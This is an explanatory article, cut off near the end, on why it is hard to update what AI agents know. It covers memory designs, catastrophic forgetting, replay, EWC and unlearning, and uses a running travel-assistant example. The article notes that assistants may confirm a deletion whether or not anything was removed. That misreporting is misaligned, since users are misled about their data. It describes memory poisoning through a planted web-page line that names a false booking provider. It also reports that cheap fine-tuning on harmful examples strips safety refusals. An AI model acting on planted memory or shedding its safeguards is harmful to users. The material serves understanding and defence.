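# Forgetting, poisoning and unlearning in AI agents: why it is hard to update what an agent knows

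## How does an agent store what it knows, and what would a clean update be?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Most agents have a memory that outlasts a single conversation, so a user who gives her address in March doesn't have to give it again in May. This memory needs upkeep because addresses change, users want some things deleted, and some of what an agent reads is false.

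Changing what an agent knows without doing damage is hard, and researchers study the difficulty under several names. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier knowledge when developers train a model on something new. Memory poisoning is putting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. All three depend on where the agent stores the knowledge.

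### Weights, context and external memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and agents, sorts what a language model knows into parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the context) and explicit external memory (a store outside the model).

The weights are the numbers in the model that are set by training. A model that names the capital of France without looking anything up is using its weights, but they contain no separate entry for France that someone could find. The context is the text the model processes when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the recent conversation, and any document it has just opened. The context has a fixed maximum size and is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. External memory is the information the agent saves outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. It can be stored as text, files, a graph of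 linked facts, or vectors (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together).

A tester can often find out whether a given fact is in the model's weights, its context or an external store. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) gives working rules for the first two. If the model still recalls the fact reliably with retrieval and tools switched off, the fact is in the weights. If the model can use the fact only while the text is in its context, and its performance varies with the text's position and length, the fact is in the context. By the same logic, if the fact goes missing when the tester disconnects the store, it was in the store. A fact can be in all three places at once.

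Suppose a company runs a travel assistant for its customers. In January a user mentions that she lives in Leeds, and the assistant stores the city along with details it infers from it, such as Leeds Bradford as her home airport and prices in pounds. In March she writes, "I have epilepsy, so please don't book overnight flights." In May she moves to Lyon. In June, while comparing hotels, the assistant reads a web page where a stranger has planted a line that names a false booking provider as her preferred one. In July she asks the assistant to forget her medical condition. The company also trains the underlying model on its conversation logs a few times a year, so any of this information may also end up in the model's weights.

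### The write and retrieve loop

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a test of deletion requests called BEMULA, and they describe an agent with memory in equations that come to this:

$$r_t = R(M_t, u_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(r_t, W_t, u_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(a_t, u_t, W_t, M_t)$$

At turn $t$, the model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, produces an answer $a_t$ from the user's message $u_t$, the recent turns $W_t$ of the session, and $r_t$, which is what a search $R$ of the memory $M_t$ finds relevant to the message. A write step then produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the recent turns, the message and the answer.

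The weights $\theta$ have no time index because the model stays frozen while the memory changes. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) distinguishes agentic memory from learning by training in the same way. Memory affects behaviour only through what the agent reads from the store and writes to it.

The answer $a_t$ is also an input to the write step, so something the model repeated or made up can become a stored memory that later answers draw on. The return of deleted information by this route is called backflow. An agent with tools has further inputs that the equations leave out, such as the text of a web page, which is also in the context when the write step runs.

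In BEMULA, a forget request, which is a user's instruction to delete particular information, arrives in ordinary language like any other $u_t$. Whether anything is deleted from $M$ depends entirely on how WRITE handles the request.

### How common designs write, overwrite and delete

The simplest design is plain retrieval over stored turns. The software saves each message with its vector and, when asked a question, fetches the few messages whose vectors are closest to the question's. It never overwrites a message. Xie and colleagues point out that it also has no way to remove one, so when a user asks it to forget something, it saves that request alongside the original message.

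Mem0, a widely used memory product, extracts facts instead. In the version described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before that pair and a summary of the whole conversation, and lists candidate facts. The software looks up the ten stored memories most similar to each candidate, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

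Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a newer version that only adds memories, on the grounds that "overwrites sometimes erased key information" and that deletes sometimes removed things the agent needed later. A user's old city and new city both stay in memory, and the system has to rank the right one first at retrieval. The company reports large gains on its recall tests. Its own figures for resolving contradictions are much weaker on BEAM, a test with up to ten million tokens of history, at 35.7 out of 100 with one million tokens and 32.5 with ten million. According to Mem0's migration guide, removing a memory now requires the delete function or an expiry date. Xie and colleagues describe the older version, which adds, updates and deletes memories, so a result for "Mem0" depends on which version the testers ran.

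*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, which later became Letta, modelled on the way operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. The system reserves part of the prompt for a small block of key facts, which the model edits by calling functions, and another part for a queue of recent messages. When the queue overflows, the software removes a batch of messages and adds them to a running summary. A database called recall storage keeps every message indefinitely. The model can therefore replace Leeds with Lyon in the block of key facts while the January message stays searchable in recall storage.

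*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores each memory as a note with the original text, a timestamp, keywords, tags, a description, a vector and links to other notes. When a new note is added, the model reviews its nearest neighbours and may rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions, replacing the old versions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) finds that the released code updates only the neighbours' descriptions and tags. A-MEM has no step that removes a note.

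Zep keeps a graph that records when facts were true. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes three tiers: the raw messages; the people, things and facts that a model extracts from them; and summaries of clusters of related items. Each fact has four timestamps, two for when it started and stopped being true and two for when the system recorded and retired it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that when a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as expired but keeps it. "Where did the user live in February?" can then still be answered correctly after the user moves, an example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). However, *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, cites a user's bug report that Zep's engine keeps old versions of the relations between items but can overwrite an item's attributes. According to Zep's documentation,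 users can remove information outright by deleting an episode (one ingested message or record), which also deletes data derived only from that episode.

LangMem, a library from the company LangChain, gives an agent tools for saving and searching memories during a conversation, and runs a background manager that extracts and merges them. By default, according to LangChain's reference pages, the manager can create and update memories but not delete them. Developers can also choose a profile, a single document that the manager updates in place, which LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* recommends when only the latest state matters. Xie and colleagues turned deletion on for their tests, but the manager could still delete only the memories it retrieved for the current batch of messages.

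Some agents store what they know in files, often with a name such as MEMORY.md. According to AAIF's overview, the coding agent Claude Code reads instructions that people write in a file called CLAUDE.md and also takes its own notes. The overview also describes Anthropic's memory tool, which lets a model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that the application controls. People can open such files, correct them and track their versions. But the files also fill up with old decisions and guesses, and an agent can give a guess the same weight as an approved instruction stored beside it.

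Most of these designs can overwrite memories, and several can delete them, but a contradiction is usually what triggers deletion. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) points out that Mem0's original DELETE removes a memory when a newer fact conflicts with it, and was never a command that a user could give. If a user wants an agent to forget "I have epilepsy", the statement is still true, so a mechanism that looks for outdated facts would not delete it.

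### One sentence, many copies

A derived copy is anything made from an original record that still carries the record's information. Depending on the design, the user's March message could produce all of the copies below. Their contents are invented, but the kinds of copy come from the systems above.

| Copy | What it might hold | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | "I have epilepsy, so please don't book overnight flights." | Plain retrieval, MemGPT, Zep |
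| Extracted fact | User has epilepsy | Mem0 |
| Tags and description | health; restrictions on flight times | A-MEM |
| Vector | Numbers computed from the text | Plain retrieval, A-MEM, Mem0 |
| Graph relation | User, has condition, epilepsy; valid from March | Zep |
| Running summary | Planning a summer trip, avoids night flights for health reasons | Mem0, MemGPT |
| Profile entry | Daytime flights only | LangMem |
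| The agent's own statement | "I've left out overnight flights because of your epilepsy." | Mem0's current version |

Few agents would hold every kind of record in the table, but many hold several. Xie and colleagues observe that deleting one copy leaves the others intact, and AAIF's overview notes that a deleted conversation can also survive in caches and shared downstream memories. Some copies are hard to recognise. "Daytime flights only" does not mention epilepsy, for example, and whether to delete it too is a matter of judgement. In A-MEM, the epilepsy note could also have changed related notes, for example by adding a health tag to a note about a hotel in Nice, where nobody would think to look for it.

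When an agent summarizes a long session, it keeps the conclusion and drops the material behind it, so a mistaken conclusion can remain after the evidence that would have exposed it is gone. Tracing copies back to their source requires provenance, a record of where a stored item came from, who caused it to be written and what was later made from it. Zep's deletion rule relies on such a record, but as worded, it doesn't remove a fact that another episode also supports. If the user mentioned her epilepsy in both March and April, deleting the March episode leaves the fact in place because the April episode supports it too.

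### What counts as a clean update

Four operations cover what people want done to an agent's knowledge. Adding stores something new. Correcting replaces an old fact with a new one. Deleting removes a fact without replacing it. Yang divides deletion into releasing a fact that has served its purpose, such as a one-time login code, and purging records outright by an identifier such as an email address. Restoring returns the memory to an earlier good state, for instance after someone discovers the false booking provider.

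The same operations are possible on weights, but they are clumsier. Developers add knowledge by training, correct it by further training or by editing the weights directly, delete it by unlearning, and restore it by loading an older saved copy of the model. Loading an older copy also discards whatever the model has learned since.

Restoring and deleting conflict, because a backup that can undo a bad write also holds whatever the user has had deleted. There is also disagreement about what counts as a correction. In Yang's tests, a correction succeeds only if the new fact appears among the top ten retrieved items and the old one does not. Mem0 holds that a system should keep both cities and the fact that the user moved. Mem0 has the better case for Leeds, provided that the assistant never books a flight from there by mistake, since the user did live there and may need the address for an insurance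 form. But when the user asks for the record of their epilepsy to be deleted, they want no history kept, so the store has to treat the two requests differently.

With that difference in mind, an update is clean if it passes five tests.

1. It takes effect. When the user asks for a flight from home in June, the search starts in Lyon.
2. It reaches what depends on it. The home airport and the currency change along with the city, and after the July request the tags, summaries and relations made from the March message stop giving the condition away.
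3. It leaves the rest alone. The assistant still knows her seat preference and her sister's birthday.
4. It lasts. The old fact does not come back next week, after a rephrased question, or when the agent next rewrites its notes.
5. It can be checked. Someone other than the agent can establish that the change happened.

An assistant can easily pass any of the first four by failing another. If it wipes its whole memory, it has forgotten the epilepsy, and if it refuses every personal question, it will never reveal it. An assistant that failed to store the fact in March also looks the same in July as one that deleted it. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues run each conversation twice, once with the forget request and once with small talk in its place. A system gets credit for forgetting only if it knew the fact in the small-talk version. They use separate questions to test whether the agent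 keeps unrelated facts, can still learn a new fact of the same kind, and reveals the old one when questioned indirectly or manipulatively.

The fifth test is the hardest for an ordinary user to apply, because she sees only the conversation. In BEMULA's dialogues, the assistant always answers a forget request by briefly confirming that the information is gone, because the researchers scripted that reply before any memory system had processed the request. A deployed assistant can give the same confirmation whether or not its write step removed anything.

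## Why does training a model on new information damage what it already knew?

Suppose the travel company trains its model on conversation logs that are full of new refund rules but don't mention visas. The model will probably learn the refund rules. It may also get worse at answering visa questions, even though nobody gave it false information about visas.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a small neural network on sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, and then trained it only on sums that add two. As the network learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. People also forget old material when they study something similar, but much less abruptly. Today's language models are much larger, but training still adjusts weights that many facts share, and the models still forget.

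### Interference between facts

Training measures the model's error on an example and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Other facts depend on the same weights, so the model's answers to other questions change too.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its prediction be

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

with both weights starting at 1. The model knows one fact, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Developers now train it on a new fact alone: the input (1, 0) should give 3. The model's answer is 1, which is too low. Because $x_2$ is zero, $w_2$ has no effect on this answer, so training changes only $w_1$, which rises until the weights are (3, 1). The new answer is now correct, but the old input gives 4.

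With half the squared error as the loss, a training step of size $\eta$ on the new example changes the old answer by

$$\Delta \hat y_{\text{old}} = \eta\,(y_{\text{new}}-\hat y_{\text{new}})\,(x_{\text{new}}\cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap, which here is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If the new input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been zero. Training would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, leaving the old answer at 2. In a language model, the corresponding factor is the overlap between gradients, which list how strongly the error depends on each weight. Overlap can also help, when both facts require the same weights to move in the same direction. When they require opposite directions, a training step that improves the model's answer on one fact worsens its answer on the other. This is also one reason a long series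 of direct edits to a model's weights can degrade it.

The two-weight model can fit both facts. With weights of (3, −1), the new input gives 3 and the old input gives 2. Training on the new fact alone never reaches these weights because the new example doesn't change $w_2$. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, reaches them because no other weights fit both examples.

Replay can't always prevent forgetting, though. If we add a third fact, that (0, 1) should give 1, no pair of weights satisfies all three, so the model can learn the new fact only by getting an old one wrong.

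### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay requires old data, which developers may not have kept. In 2017 Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed a method that works without it, in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to move the weights that mattered for the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

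Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's old answers are to changes in that weight. A weight with a low $F_i$ can change with little penalty.

In the worked example, both weights matter equally for the old fact, so both get the same penalty. If the penalty is also as strong as the new error, training minimises

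$$(w_1-3)^2 + (w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2$$

and ends at (2, 1). The old input now gives 3 and the new one gives 2, so each answer is off by 1. Adjusting $\lambda$ only moves the error from one fact to the other. A stronger penalty keeps $w_1$ closer to 1 and a weaker one lets it approach 3, but $w_2$ never moves and the two errors always add up to 2.

EWC misses the joint solution because it prices each weight separately. The squared error on the old fact, written out in full, is

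$$(w_1+w_2-2)^2 = (w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2+2(w_1-1)(w_2-1)$$

EWC keeps the first two terms and drops the last, which accounts for how a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other. At (3, −1), the first two terms add up to 8 and the last is −8. EWC therefore gives a penalty of 8 to a move that doesn't damage the old fact. It drops terms like the last one because a model with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs of weights, too many to store a number for each.

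### How much do language models forget?

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of one to seven billion weights on a series of tasks, then tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Models across that whole range of sizes forgot, and the larger ones lost more, possibly because they had scored higher to begin with.

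More recently, *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the remedies by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on up to fifteen tasks in sequence, with 1,000 training examples for each. The replay methods could keep 2% of each task's examples. The table gives the average score over all the tasks at the end of training and, for one benchmark, how far the scores on earlier tasks had changed since the model first learned them.

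| Training method | Long Sequence, 15 tasks: final score | SuperNI, 15 writing tasks: final score | SuperNI: average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 36.0 | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 32.9 | −18.6 |
| Replay mixed into training | 65.1 | 34.6 | −14.1 |
| FOREVER | 69.4 | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| All tasks together | 77.8 | 48.2 | none |

The bottom row matters most for explaining the damage. The model scored 77.8 when trained on all fifteen tasks together, so it had enough capacity to learn them all. It scored 36.0 when trained on them one at a time, for the same reason that the two-weight model never reached (3, −1).

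FOREVER, the researchers' own method, spaces its replay sessions at widening intervals, like a student revising after one, two, four and seven days. It measures a "day" by how far the weights have moved instead of by counting training steps. During replay, it also adds a penalty for moving any weight away from its old value. This is a cruder form of EWC's penalty because it treats all weights equally. FOREVER's gain over mixed replay is smaller than the gain from using any replay at all on the Long Sequence tasks.

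EWC did much worse when Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks from the TRACE benchmark, in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*. It averaged 22.7, against 36.5 for training on one task after another with no protection. On a second benchmark, with the older model GPT-2, EWC scored 0.24 on the last of ten tasks, where unprotected training scored 10.58. Forgetting can't explain that failure, because the model had only just trained on the task. It looks as though the penalty, or a poor estimate of the Fisher information, stopped the model from learning. Replay also scored slightly lower than unprotected training on TRACE, at 33.4. It is therefore hard to predict how well a method will work on a given model until someone has tuned it for that model.

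### Replay without the old data

Most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish the data they trained it on, so a company that fine-tunes such a model has nothing to replay. But a language model can produce text that resembles its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sampled text from it, and added a second term to the training loss:

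$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word predictions of the frozen copy and those of the model in training. KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and large when $q$ gives little probability to outputs that $p$ makes likely. Unlike EWC, which penalises changes to the weights, this term penalises changes to the model's predictions. The weights can change by any amount as long as the old predictions stay the same, so a penalty of this kind would allow the two-weight model to reach (3, −1).

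The researchers first trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Ordinary training wiped out its accuracy on earlier tasks, but self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The results included the start of a medical trial report and a Python script. When they applied the KL term to that text, the model learned Verilog and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

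The KL term worked equally well on a public text collection that stood in for Llama's unpublished training data. Ordinary next-word training on the same collection caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that this training forced the model to learn the substitute text as well as the new information, when replay was meant to preserve what it already knew.

Replay fails when the model has no room for more information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store roughly two to four bits of information per weight. They trained two copies of a model with six million weights, one on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The lightly trained copy improved its Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained copy gained only as much in Spanish as it lost in English, like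 the two-weight model given a third fact. They also found that larger models forget less than smaller ones that start at the same level of performance. Luo and colleagues' larger models started at a higher level, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

This could be a problem for a travel company that uses a small model to save money. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, and those models may have the least capacity left to learn new information. But Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million weights, and usually with a single new task, so it isn't clear how soon a commercial model would reach the limit.

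Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced forgetting, but halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to learn the same material. With replay, large steps did not cause the usual damage.

Self-generated replay preserves whatever the model would have produced before, including outdated information. If the travel assistant's weights associate a user with Leeds, a sampled text may reinforce that association while the new training is meant to replace it with Lyon. Whoever trains the model therefore has to keep outdated material out of the replay set.

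### Changing fewer weights

Another way to limit interference is to change less of the model. The most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + AB$. Training then adjusts far fewer weights. But the layer adds $AB$ for every input, so the change made for refunds also applies to a question about visas.

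Evidence on whether LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. Biderman, Portes and colleagues reported in 2024 that *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, but Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more when they fine-tuned a general model on mathematical text. LoRA alone did not prevent forgetting in the FOREVER comparison, where every method used it and training without any other protection ended at 8.2 on SuperNI.

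A more selective design gives the model a large table of small memory slots and updates only a few of them at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer of a million slots. These slots are weights inside the model, unlike an agent's external memory. For each token, the layer compares its input with a set of learned keys, picks the best matches (32 for each of four lookups), and blends the contents of their slots into its output.

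Most slots therefore play no part in any given answer, but updating every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers looked for slots that the new fact uses heavily and other text seldom uses. They borrowed a score from document search, where it picks out the words that distinguish one document from the rest:

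$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_B(i)+1}$$

The first factor is slot $i$'s share of all lookups on the new material, where $c(i)$ is the number of times the slot is looked up. In the second, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general web text, and $n_B(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in every batch scores zero. Training then updates only the top-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main test, and freezes everything else.

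In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. This resembles a deployed assistant that updates its weights as soon as a user tells it something, and it is a hard case because each batch contains so little variety. Training lowered the model's scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which learned the new facts at least as well.

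Those percentages are relative to a low starting score. In the researchers' supplementary runs, models that training had barely changed scored about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so an 89% drop left a score close to zero. The researchers also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the sparse method than for the others. They report that sparse updates still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimiser, and that switching the other methods to the sparse method's optimiser made them forget less but also learn less.

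Lin and colleagues built the memory layer in before the model's original training, so their method can't be used on an ordinary finished model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory layers to an existing model. It too reports quick learning with minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary design and estimate which weights matter. They trace each prediction backwards through the network and give every weight a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each old task. When the model trains on a new task, they multiply each weight's gradient by one minus its highest past score, so that important weights barely change. On TRACE, this method averaged 42.0, compared with 36.5 for unprotected training. With GPT-2, they write that it wins nine of ten tasks, but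 their published scores show five outright wins and one tie, with an overall average of 7.92 against 7.57 for replay.

They also fine-tuned separate copies of Llama on writing summaries and completing code, and found that the two tasks relied on largely different weights. When one copy learned both tasks in sequence, the important weights for each overlapped much more, so the second task was probably altering weights that the first one needed. But shrinking gradients has the same limitation as EWC. In the two-weight example, the new fact's gradient for $w_2$ is zero, so scaling it leaves $w_2$ unchanged.

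### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Developers fine-tune models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on older tests, while the supervised ones scored considerably worse.

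The researchers propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. If they are right, developers can estimate the damage to old skills without testing any old skills, which is useful when nobody could list them all.

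To test the idea, they built a small problem with many correct answers. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Shown a 4, the network might at first say "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% of the time and "7" 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "8", so in the ideal case the network stops saying "7" and keeps the other two answers in the same proportion, saying "4" two-thirds of the time and "8" one-third. Supervised training might use "0" as the label for every even digit, which is also correct but moves the network towards an answer it hardly ever gave.

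The researchers measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising items of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes, scaled by Fisher information much as in EWC, accounted for 58%. In the two-weight example too, moving to (3, −1) causes no forgetting, even though it is further from the starting weights than (3, 1).

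They then worked out which supervised labels would change the network least while always being correct. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage comes from training on answers the model was already fairly likely to give, not from reinforcement learning itself. Lai, Zhao and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2025, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version that ignored wrong answers, and it forgot no more than the standard version.

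The rule is weaker for language models, where the same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning forgets less, but it found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and in some of its comparisons a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. The two-weight model shows how the rule can fail. With weights of (3, 1) or (3, −1), the model gives the same answer to the new input, so any measurement on the new task gives the same result for both, but one has lost the old fact and the other has kept it. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a shift on the new task should disturb old knowledge, and that nobody has checked the rule on the largest models.

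Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, so agents are a natural place to try this. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 agents trained in one simulated environment and then another. An agent with seven billion weights scored 86.5 on WebShop, an online shopping simulation, and still scored 86.3 after further training on TextCraft, a crafting game. Agents trained on all five environments in sequence performed about as well as agents trained on a mixture of them, though their scores dropped more in a household simulation and a question-answering environment.

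Skills that the agents had never trained on were more vulnerable than the practised skills covered by those results. The same model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 before any training to 10.3 after training only on BabyAI, a grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers found that the agent had come to depend on the list. A developer who tested only the environments used in training would have missed the drop.

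### Erased, or no longer expressed?

A lower test score doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. The BabyAI agent may know as much about shopping as before but fail to produce a valid action without a list to choose from.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for this kind of explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They suggest that a model in effect first infers what kind of task a prompt is setting, and that fine-tuning biases this step towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. That data is mostly in English, so they translated prompts into other languages to make them less similar to it. Some abilities that had apparently disappeared came back, including the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Translating a prompt can't restore an ability that training has erased, so these abilities must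 have survived fine-tuning.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues called the effect "spurious forgetting" in a 2025 paper, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Using an artificial dataset, they found that the first steps of training on a new task disrupt the link between a type of question and the knowledge needed to answer it, while much of the knowledge survives. They proposed freezing the model's lower layers to reduce the forgetting. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on the TRACE benchmark, it averaged 33.1, lower than training with no protection against forgetting, and it made little difference on their other benchmark. Zheng and Cai's explanation could still be right even if freezing layers is unreliable.

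But some forgetting is real. Marek and colleagues separated the two kinds in their experiments by starting each text with a label for the collection it came from. Without the label, a model fine-tuned on Spanish might do worse on English text merely because it was predicting Spanish. Even with the label, their heavily trained small model got worse at English as it got better at Spanish, which is what one would expect if new information was overwriting old.

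A developer can often find out which kind of loss has occurred by briefly retraining the model on some of the old facts and then testing it on others left out of the retraining. If the others come back too, they were still in the weights, and repairing the damage takes little training. Material that a developer has tried to unlearn can return in the same way.

### Losing safety training

Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and fine-tuning them afterwards can undo this. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, also reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the refusals, though by less.

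Interference is a plausible explanation. A typical fine-tuning set contains thousands of examples in which a user asks for something and the assistant provides it. If the travel company trains on logs of helpful replies about refunds, every example trains the model to comply and none calls for a refusal. The model already had the knowledge needed for harmful answers. When Kotha and colleagues translated harmful requests into other languages, ChatGPT produced content that its safety training had suppressed in English.

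It is unclear how well the remedies for forgetting protect refusals. Lin and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Marek and colleagues tested for damage to knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills, but did not report whether their models still refused dangerous requests. Self-generated replay may protect refusals poorly, because the text that Llama produced from a bare opening marker looked like web pages and code. Keeping the model's predictions steady on such text does not directly protect its behaviour when a user asks for something harmful.

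Developers can include refusals in the replay data. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data, the resulting models were safer than those fine-tuned without such examples, but less safe than the original model.

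## Does keeping knowledge outside the model prevent forgetting?

If the travel company freezes its model's weights and saves the new refund rules in an external memory, adding the rules can't damage what the weights hold about visas. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) claims that the approach ensures "immunity to catastrophic forgetting". Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, write that a frozen model with an external graph of events is "inherently protected" from such forgetting.

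Keeping knowledge outside the model does prevent forgetting in the weights. With an empty context, a frozen model will answer visa questions as well in December as it did in January. But an agent also depends on what its memory puts into the context, and that memory keeps changing. DYNA itself deletes events that are older than a set limit or have few links to other events, so the agent loses them even though the model's weights have not changed.

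### Old records crowd out new ones

An agent's search returns only a few records, however many the memory holds. Suppose the travel assistant's search returns three. The user wrote in May that she had moved to Lyon, and in June she asks for "a flight from home". The memory also holds four old requests for flights from Leeds. If three of those match her new request more closely than the Lyon message does, the Lyon message doesn't reach the model, even though it is still stored.

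Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested this with 50 travel-planning scenarios. In each one, a newer fact had replaced an older one, and the right answer depended on the newer fact. The researchers added other memories while keeping the question, the answer and the relevant records the same. The search returned the top three records, and they split the agent's success into two parts:

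$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Pr(\text{found}) \times \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{found})$$

If the search finds the Lyon message 80% of the time and the model uses it correctly in 75% of those cases, the assistant gets 60% of its bookings right. Returning more records would make the search more likely to find the message, but the model would also see more Leeds bookings, which could make it less likely to use the message correctly.

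Harmless additions to the memory had little effect, even as it grew. The agent became much worse at adopting the new fact when Ding and colleagues added repeats of the old one, or records that gave a conflicting value for the same item. Keyword search was most sensitive to repeated wording and direct conflicts, and vector search to memories with related meanings. Although the agent kept using old facts more often, it was little better at ignoring temporary changes.

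*MINTEval* (2026) found that distracting records hurt answers to questions about counts and histories more than answers to simple lookups. To count a user's flights to Nice, for example, the agent needs every relevant record, and missing one makes the count wrong.

In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) found that a system answered questions much less accurately when many conversations were pooled. They stored long chat histories as graphs and tested the system on 500 questions about them from the LongMemEval benchmark. It answered 45.4% correctly when each question's history had its own graph, but 30.0% when all the histories shared one graph. The researchers attributed the drop to interference between conversations. Their software merges items that share a type and a title, so it may also have confused different people's details.

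### Summaries and rewrites drop details

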